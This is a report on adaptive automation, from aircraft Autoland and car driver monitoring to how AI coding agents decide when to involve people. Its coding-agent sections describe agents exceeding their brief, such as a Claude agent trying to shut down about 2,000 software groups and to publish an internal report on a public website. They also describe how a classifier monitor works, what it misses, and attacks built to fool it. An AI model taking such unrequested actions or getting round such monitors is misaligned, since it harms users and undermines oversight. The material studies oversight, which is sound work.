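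The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways the system can start. Someone on board can press a button. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it, checks whether the pilot responds, and starts the landing if the pilot does not. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, that descent begins immediately if the cabin loses pressure. It also begins if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time and nobody presses anything when the displays show "Are you alert?"

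Autoland then chooses an airport based on the weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower. It flies there, announces itself on the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It cannot avoid other traffic, follow a controller's instructions or find out that a runway is closed. A pilot can cancel it with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. A message then explains how to restart it, in case a passenger cancelled it by mistake.

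The FAA certified Autoland in 2020, partly because Garmin's safety case assumed that the crew were already incapacitated, which avoided the certification problem that adaptive cockpits face. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this was a "post-catastrophic" event with little chance of a good outcome. The authorities could therefore accept a less reliable system than the automatic landing equipment on airliners, which has double or triple redundancy. Straub would not say which requirements they had relaxed. Requiring the airliner standard would have made the system too expensive for small aircraft.

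The first real emergency in which Garmin's Autoland was used did not fit the assumption that the pilot is incapacitated. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their masks, and when the emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically, they left them on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's reasons, including cloud, icing, mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's "all-or-nothing" design. The operator said that the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over. The aircraft was broadcasting that its pilot was incapacitated, and the tower treated it as having no radio. One of the pilots could be heard on the emergency frequency but could not change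 frequency without cancelling Autoland. The aircraft landed safely near Denver and flew again the next day.

A check for unresponsiveness cannot distinguish pilots who are unconscious from pilots who have chosen to do nothing. This matters because the value of the system depends on who is in the cockpit. Let *p* be the probability that the crew are incapacitated when Autoland engages, *f* the probability that Autoland crashes, and *h* the probability that a conscious crew would crash in the same conditions. If an aircraft with an incapacitated crew always crashes, leaving Autoland on reduces the risk of a crash by

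p + (1 − p)h − f.

When *p* is close to 1, Autoland is worth having even if it fails one time in ten. With a conscious crew, *p* is zero and the reduction is only *h* − *f*, so leaving Autoland on makes sense only if the pilots' own landing would be riskier. The King Air's pilots may well have judged that it would be, since they were in ice and cloud over mountains with an unknown fault. But they did not know *f*, and the relaxed standard permits a higher *f* than an airliner's equipment would have.

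The pilots also had little other guidance. The Air Current reports that the supplement to the King Air's flight manual describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention, for example, that the system cannot break off a landing and try again. The supplement limits use of the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, while King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The Air Current thought the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong. Garmin had designed the screen for frightened passengers and given less thought to what a conscious pilot might want, such as control of the radio. The company told The Air Current that it would look for improvements.

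In *He Says, She Says*, two flying instructors who train people in these aircraft disagreed about the decision, though both accepted that the system had worked. Joe Casey argued that the landing was not a true save, since the crew could probably have coped, and worried that it would encourage pilots to push buttons when they should fly. Deanna Casey thought the decision was legitimate, but she would probably have taken over and expected future training to teach pilots to do so.

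Autoland has had very few opportunities to work. Joe Casey roughly estimated that aircraft equipped with it had flown 250,000 hours by then. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that by October 2026 it was available on more than 15 aircraft models and that the King Air was still its only recorded emergency use. At 59 false triggers every ten hours, the workload detector in the earlier example would have produced about 1.5 million false triggers in 250,000 hours.

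### What got through in cars

Cars have the same simple kinds of adaptive functions as aircraft. Automatic emergency braking, for example, responds to an obstacle, takes over one task for a moment and leaves the driver in charge of the rest. This suggests that neither certification nor expense was the main obstacle to richer adaptive automation, because carmakers face lighter approval requirements than aircraft makers and can spread the cost of a system over far more vehicles.

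Driver monitoring comes closer to the original idea because it responds to the person. In the Florida court case, for example, Autopilot's lockouts returned the steering to the driver, which researchers had hoped would keep people engaged. That driver was locked out 23 times without becoming more attentive, though one case cannot show how lockouts affect drivers in general.

Cars can also hand back control because the automation has reached its limits. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5, which needs no driver. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and asks the driver to take over when they end. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as the first fully certified Level 3 system. In 2022 it worked only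 on parts of the German motorway network, at up to 60 km/h. An updated version in 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h and covered the whole network under certain conditions.

Like the reactor control system that drops to manual, a Level 3 car reallocates control according to the machine's state, whether or not the driver is ready. The handover is also the hard part, as it was in Cabrall and colleagues' simulator. Studies that Halin and colleagues review found that dense traffic affected how quickly and how well drivers took over.

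Drivers still make most of the adjustments to automation in cars. Halin and colleagues describe a study of real driving in which Gershon and co-workers found that people often changed the level of automation, and not necessarily to avoid immediate danger. Often the car's abilities did not match what they expected or preferred.

Their own experiment tested what influences that choice. Twenty-nine people drove the same simulated route six times, for about eight minutes each time. They could use adaptive cruise control whenever they liked. It matches the speed of the car ahead but, despite its name, is not adaptive automation. Traffic had three levels of difficulty, and the drivers did mental arithmetic in half of the drives. They used cruise control less when the traffic was more complex, but the arithmetic made no significant difference.

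If this holds on real roads, drivers adjust automation to the road but don't compensate for their own mental load, which would be an argument for a system that does it for them. But in the simulator, the brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers had to turn cruise control off with a button before they could brake. This may have affected the result, because people might well avoid such a system in heavy traffic whatever they thought of automation. With 29 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of mental load.

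Researchers continue to propose richer systems. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, suggest adjusting the automation continuously to the driver, the road and the vehicle. Each of the three gets a score from 0 to 1. A driver deficit of 0 means someone fully able to drive, and 1 means someone unable to contribute. A vehicle deficit of 0 means full automation, and 1 means none. For a road of fixed difficulty, the cumulative deficit is

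cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1.

If a car can do half of the driving, its deficit is 0.5. With a tired driver whose deficit is 0.3, the two deficits minus 1 come to −0.2, so the driver and car together have more capacity than the job needs. If the driver becomes drowsier and the deficit rises to 0.7, the result is +0.2, and the two can no longer do the job together. The car should act before then, for instance by making a safe stop.

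The formula assumes that driver and car cooperate perfectly and that the abilities of one can replace those of the other. A car that keeps its lane and its distance may not make up for a driver who has failed to notice a child by the road. Halin and colleagues present the formula as a first simplification. They say that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the driver's deficit or the difficulty of the road, and that the model linking them to risk has not been built. There is therefore no evidence yet from this proposal on whether such a car would be safer, half a century after Rouse made a similar proposal for aircraft.

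Cars are evidence against certification as a general explanation, because they face lighter approval than aircraft and still none divides the driving according to how busy the driver seems. Cost also explains less for cars, since some already monitor their drivers. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of inferring what a person needs and of handing tasks back safely, which is much the same in a car as in a cockpit.

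### What the survivors share

| Function | Trigger | What changes | How the person overrides it | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted collision with the ground | The machine flies the pull-up | Pilot override | Once the aircraft is climbing clear |
| Automatic emergency descent | Low cabin pressure; on the Airbus, also no reaction for 15 seconds | The machine flies the descent | Reacting in time (Airbus) or disengaging the autopilot (Honeywell) | When the crew take over |
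| Emergency Autoland | Button, or no response after erratic flight or an emergency descent | The machine does everything until the engines stop | One press of a button | When a pilot cancels it, or after landing |
| Autopilot lockout | Repeated ignored warnings | The driver gets the steering back | Stopping, then shifting into Park and back | The driver already has it |

All four act on a physical event or on a person's failure to respond, and none on an estimate of workload. Unresponsiveness, like workload, describes the operator, but it is far easier to detect that someone has not answered a prompt than that they are too busy. The person can also correct a mistaken detection by answering.

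Most adaptive functions that reached service take on a single manoeuvre. Autoland is the exception because it takes over the whole flight, but that also leaves no doubt about who is doing what. Anna Dietrich, a certification specialist, argued in an interview with The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it removes opportunities for people and machines to misunderstand each other. Two conscious pilots had trouble with Autoland when they wanted to do part of the job, such as the radio calls, because the design did not allow it.

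The aircraft functions take control and return it once, which avoids repeated switching around a threshold. Lockouts and Level 3 handovers instead begin by passing control from the machine to the person, and they have a weaker record or a harder problem. A person can stop any of the aircraft functions, though the King Air shows that being able to cancel everything quickly is a poor substitute for being able to adjust the help.

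These functions mostly leave people no worse off if they never act. If Auto GCAS never acts, an F-16 pilot flies as pilots did before 2014. This avoids the certification dilemma over how rarely an adaptive system must fail. The Level 3 car is again the exception. Its driver has stopped watching the road because the car is supposed to request help when it needs it, so a missing request could be fatal. Joe Casey's worry about button-pushing suggests that even an idle system might do harm more slowly, if pilots practise less because they expect it to save them.

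People can also see when these functions have worked. When a pilot loses consciousness and still lands alive, that is convincing evidence, and the Air Force can count such cases. The designers of workload-based systems have to rely on experiments, because nobody can count the mistakes that an overloaded pilot would have made if a machine had not taken over the radio.

The pattern need not rule out every use of inferred workload. A car that held back a phone call while its driver crossed a busy junction could work from a rough estimate, because a mistake would only delay the call. The risk grows with the importance of the task being transferred between person and machine. The nuclear control room plans are consistent with this, since they limited automatic changes to alarms and displays.

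For future Army aircraft, Vogl and colleagues expect that automation which engages quickly when an extreme event compromises the pilot would save lives. They also hope that continuous adjustment to the pilot's state could prevent both overload and boredom. The aircraft functions already in service do only the first, and none gives a bored pilot something to do. One of the ten recommendations Vogl and colleagues draw from recent aviation research is training that periodically returns manual control to pilots. Airlines or plant operators can schedule this without an adaptive system.

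## How do AI systems now decide when to involve a person?

Software developers increasingly supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that publicly available models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company does not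 define a contribution. By the company's account, Claude also "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026).

If reading one engineer's daily code took half an hour in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. People cannot check all of it line by line, so there has to be some way to choose what they review.

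In these systems, the task that shifts between people and software is mostly checking. The agent does the work whether a person approves each step, another program approves it, or nobody does. The scheme is static if the designer decides who, if anyone, approves each step, adaptable if the user decides, and adaptive if the software decides.

### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started with a static scheme. It asked for approval before every file change and every command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. These requests depended only on the type of action, not on anything about the user.

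Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

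An Anthropic experiment tested attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to an automatic checker, described below.

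| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Using both in sequence would therefore have raised the share caught by little more than half a percentage point over the checker alone. Six commands are too few to say much about the difference, but there is no sign that the testers were good at catching what the checker missed.

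Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and testers who click through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. The decline still resembles the results of the old vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited.

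The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Developers at work may do better, but differences in motivation cannot easily explain a gap as large as 14% to 89%. Anthropic, which sells the checker, designed the study. The study tested only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often people or software wrongly stop harmless ones.

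Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed general tools such as the Python interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

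This is adaptable automation, and it shows a weakness that the cockpit and driving experiments only hinted at. Users adjusted the automation only to reduce interruptions, and a rule written when someone is busy stays in force until somebody removes it. Anthropic does not report whether people switched the requests back on for riskier work, and nothing in these figures suggests that they did.

### Automatic approval

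Anthropic moved most approvals from people to a second AI model. In August 2026 it made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large companies and customers who use its models through other services still had to choose it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic, the system lets file reads and searches go ahead without a check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A model called the classifier decides whether to allow or block other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

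The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results of earlier actions because they might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. The classifier applies more than 20 rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, or sending internal data to an outside service. A rule might not apply if the user clearly asked for the action.

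The model decides whether to block an action in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Type of error | Quick pass alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless actions (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
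| Allowing real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowing artificial attempts to leak data (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The designers chose to miss a larger number of dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which got past, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, it stops at that point instead.

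These thresholds work only because false alarms are rare. With the quick pass alone, a session would reach 20 blocks after roughly 235 harmless actions (20 ÷ 0.085). With both stages, it would take about 5,000. Three false alarms in a row should be very rare if the errors are independent, so a run of three probably means that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not, or that the classifier is misjudging the task and will continue to do so. Either is a good reason to call the user.

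Even so, most individual blocks may be wrong. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct. The imaginary workload detector in the earlier cockpit example had a similar rate, 16%, but its mistakes took work away from a pilot who was coping. A wrong block by the classifier usually just makes the agent try again, and the user may never notice, so the software can tolerate many false alarms.

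The misses are harder to deal with. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The Pilot's Associate also had to infer what a person wanted from incomplete evidence, though the classifier at least has the user's written instructions to work from.

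Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it cannot give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that teams and companies using auto mode submit about 25% more batches of finished code, but enthusiastic users may adopt the mode earlier.

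In a separate test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were built to fool the classifier, so these figures are not its miss rates in ordinary work.

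Some of the actions the classifier stopped inside Anthropic would have done a lot of damage. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that automatic approval is better than constant requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Whether auto mode is an improvement therefore depends mainly on how many users review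 carefully, and the experiment suggests that few do so for long.

### Interrupting, and stopping to ask

A user who stops approving each action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users shift towards this as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.

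Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching for trouble. The data fit both that reading and others. Someone who approves actions by hand can reject a bad one when the agent requests it, and so has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning. Interruptions are also not always corrections. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or correct something, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

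By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often over time. Their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions would be reasonable if the agent needed less correcting, but the average could also have fallen because staff were paying less attention.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom as well as getting better ones. At that time, METR judged Claude Opus 4.5 able to do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, because METR's figure measures how difficult a task is for people, not how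 long the model runs.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Anthropic could see only individual actions, not the customers' whole systems, so a person may have checked some agents' results at the end.

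Claude also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping:

| Reason Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
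| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

This is adaptive, since the software decides when to bring the person in, but unlike the Toulouse radar screen, it has no stated threshold. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and the point at which it asks results from that training. Nobody can look up that point or adjust it as an engineer would adjust an invoking threshold. Users can learn it only by experience, and it may change with the next model.

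Unlike an operator-state trigger, a question lets the person know why the machine has stopped. A question such as "Which of these two approaches do you prefer?" also requires a judgement, whereas a permission request requires only consent. This may be one reason people reject plans much more often than commands.

Claude asks more often on hard tasks, so its questions are not random, but they may still come at the wrong moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should, and that features such as a planning mode affect how often it asks. A better test would compare failed tasks with successful ones and count how often Claude had asked about the decision that caused the failure.

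### Passing hard cases to a person

Outside coding, AI systems commonly handle most cases themselves and pass the risky or uncertain ones to a person. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes this as the standard approach in computer security, where software flags possible intrusions and the model's confidence determines which alerts an analyst sees. The paper cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and judged 83% to be false alarms.

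Conklin and colleagues object that such systems treat the reviewer's capacity as constant. A simple rule shows why this matters. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is wrong about a case, *c* the cost of the mistake, *s* the probability that the reviewer would catch it, and *r* the cost of a review. Passing the case on is worthwhile when

q × s × c > r.

In an invented example where a mistake costs $10,000 and a review costs $5, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes should see every case with more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being wrong. The cut-off rises to about 1 in 340 if the reviewer catches 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, and to 1 in 100 at 5%. A system should therefore send a tired reviewer, who catches fewer mistakes, only much riskier cases. If it keeps sending the same number, it wastes most of the reviews and tires the reviewer further.

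Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that makes this adjustment. It is designed for a fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans weapon use, and who would also watch a security display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. The system would infer the technician's workload from what the boat is doing, without using sensors attached to the technician. It would set the estimate to high if a weapon is powered, a torpedo is in the water, the boat is at periscope depth, there are more than 15 tracked contacts, or there have been three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. It would set the estimate to low if there are fewer than five contacts or the boat is in a training exercise.

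For each piece of machine reasoning about an alert, the system would choose one of four responses. It could handle the alert alone and keep a record, ask the sailor to check the single riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send the alert to specialists ashore if the boat can communicate. As the estimated workload rises, fewer alerts would reach the sailor.

This is dangerous because the display would show fewer alerts when an intrusion could do the most harm. The proposal therefore also estimates the boat's exposure to attack, based mainly on whether its communications are active, and involves the sailor more readily when exposure is high. A boat evading a torpedo with no outside connection has a busy crew but little exposure, so minor alerts can wait. A boat exchanging routine messages in calm conditions is more exposed, but its crew is less busy. When workload and exposure are both high,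 the decision depends on how important the alert is and whether help is available ashore.

Among current proposals, this comes closest to what Rouse and the Navy researchers had in mind, because the division of work depends on how busy a person probably is. The Dutch naval workstation used the number and type of tracks in a similar way. The thresholds are guesses for now, and Conklin and colleagues say they need calibrating against recorded data and reviewers' performance. They also present the idea that the environment predicts the quality of review as a hypothesis to test. The rules leave out the volume of other alerts, partly because an attacker might influence it, but the description of the capacity estimate includes it. An attacker who could flood the display might then make the system rate the sailor as too busy to see the attack.

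### Making people think

The schemes described so far try to use less of a person's attention. Others try to keep the person practised or alert, which was the original aim of handing tasks back.

An assistant can hold back its answer until the user has written one, or delay it long enough for the user to start thinking. The scheme is static if this happens every time, adaptable if users can turn it off, and adaptive if it applies only when, say, a user has accepted the last 30 suggestions unchanged. A milder version shows evidence without giving a verdict. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who followed analysts using language models in a working security centre. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of events and build up context, and made the final judgement themselves. Singh and colleagues recommended that such tools show evidence instead of recommendations.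 This agrees with what Lorenz and colleagues found in 2001 about aids that only guide a search. Users lose the time that the answer would have saved, and this loss falls hardest on those who are already overloaded.

Conklin and colleagues also require their system to send the sailor some routine cases that it could have handled alone, which they call forced-review sampling. Their reason is that when a system takes over more of the work under load, the operator could learn to approve whatever it produces. The system would also store every case it handled alone, so that someone could later examine what the operator had not seen. At least as they describe it, the sampling rate does not depend on how the operator is doing, so this part of the design is closer to a fixed schedule than to adaptive automation.

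Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Anthropic used one per tester to measure a whole group, but a handful per person would be enough to assess an individual. Suppose a team plants five dangerous commands among the requests each reviewer sees in a month. A reviewer who normally catches 90% would catch at least three of them 99% of the time. One who catches 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's study, would do so only about 2% of the time. Five false requests among several hundred real ones would add little work, and they would give people something to find on a display where real dangers are rare. Making them realistic would be harder, and if reviewers learn to recognise the planted commands, the test will measure only that skill.

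A planted error could serve as a performance trigger, though it does not change the allocation by itself. A reviewer who missed two in a row might get a simpler screen, a break or an automatic checker. Planted errors would also let a system measure the performance of people who otherwise do little but supervise.

Scheduled work without AI is the simplest of these ideas and the closest to Bainbridge's shift of manual control. It follows the calendar, so it is static. Anthropic's figures do not measure how much practice its engineers still get. Taken literally, the tenth of the code that Claude did not write could be as much as four and a half times what an engineer contributed in 2024, so it is doubtful that contributions measure work done by hand. Without a better measure, a company cannot tell whether it needs such a schedule, and the experiments that Johnson reviewed do not help either.

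### What the schemes respond to

| Scheme | What it senses | Threshold | What changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | Type of action | Any file change or command | The user approves or rejects it | Static |
| Users' own rules and bypass modes | Nothing | The user's choice | The requests stop | Adaptable |
| Auto mode | Risk of each action and the number of blocks | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Approval returns to the user | Adaptive |
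| Questions from the model | Ambiguity in the task | Learned in training, not stated | Work waits for an answer | Adaptive |
| Passing on risky cases | The model's confidence | Set by the designer | A person judges the case | Adaptive |
| Submarine proposal | Risk, the boat's activity and its communications | Candidate rules, uncalibrated | How much the operator reviews | Adaptive |
| Answers held back | Whether the user has answered | Any answer, or a fixed delay | The answer appears | Usually static |
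| Planted errors | Whether the reviewer notices | None needed | Nothing, unless someone acts on the result | Static |
| Scheduled work without AI | The date | A timetable | The person does the task | Static |

AI agents now use adaptive automation every day, on a scale that no cockpit system reached. But these schemes respond to the action, the task or problems the machine runs into, not to the person's state. Auto mode returns approval to the user after 20 blocked actions, whether the user has been watching closely or has been away, much as the reactor control system returns to manual when something goes wrong in the plant.

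Monitoring the person would be easier with a coding agent than in an aircraft, because the agent already records how many requests a user has answered, how quickly, and how many the user has rejected. It can detect without electrodes that someone has approved the last 60 commands in under a second each. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the number of requests alone carries some information. A system could use that number to move approvals to the classifier, or to ask fewer and more important questions, before the reviewer stops reading. Setting the threshold for this change would take a study that follows the same reviewers through a whole working day, with several planted commands each.

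## Which of the old obstacles apply to supervising AI?

A company that sells a coding agent can send out an update that changes how often the agent consults its user. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted to move approvals from a pilot to a computer would first have to convince an aviation authority that the change was safe.

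### Approval before release

Most AI assistants and agents need no approval before release. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk and leaves those with little or no risk unregulated. Developers can therefore release adaptive schemes without proving that they work. One advantage is that a scheme in use produces evidence about real work, which the adaptive cockpits never did. But customers rely on the scheme while the developer is still finding out how well it works, and outsiders see only the results the developer publishes.

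The old rules still apply to regulated products. A sedation machine that uses AI needs a medical regulator's approval, as Sedasys did. The FAA regards AI-based systems as a form of automation, so an AI that adjusted its help to a pilot's workload would have to meet the same requirements for reliability and predictable behaviour as other cockpit equipment.

The AI Act's high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, education and policing, fall in between. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

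This duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly bought the EU more time.

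Like the designers of adaptive cockpits, providers therefore have few official figures to work to. Article 14 does not state what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider whose reviewers caught only one error in seven might still claim to comply because its system had a stop button, clear displays and a warning about automation bias. Nobody will know whether "effectively" demands more until regulators and courts apply it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

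The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%.

If both tend to miss the same ones, the second person adds much less.

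### Do the records measure attention?

Coding agents already record approvals and review times, and in one laboratory study such records were more informative than sensors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that they missed in the other two. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart and breathing.

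Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times include repairs, so some of the difference was probably a result of finding the fault. Neither the gaze data nor the signals from the watch reliably separated the two kinds of task. A system that had to decide whether to intervene would need a sign of inattention before the person approved the work.

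Counting people's checks would be no better, because it would have made almost everyone look careful. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again, but they produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants' confidence was no guide either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault.

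Records from real projects are even harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The median delay between the submission of code and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A system that treated longer delays as a sign of care would have rated these reviewers as far more careful, when the code had probably just waited longer for attention.

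Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were approving out of habit. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the main agents also received updates that year, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The records cannot show whether reviewers were inattentive or justifiably trusted the code, because nobody knew which code was faulty. Distinguishing the two would require faults that someone had planted or later confirmed.

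Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest some subtler signs, such as review time that does not rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated, or a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes go up. They warn that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer who learns that the system flags approvals made within a second can wait two seconds.

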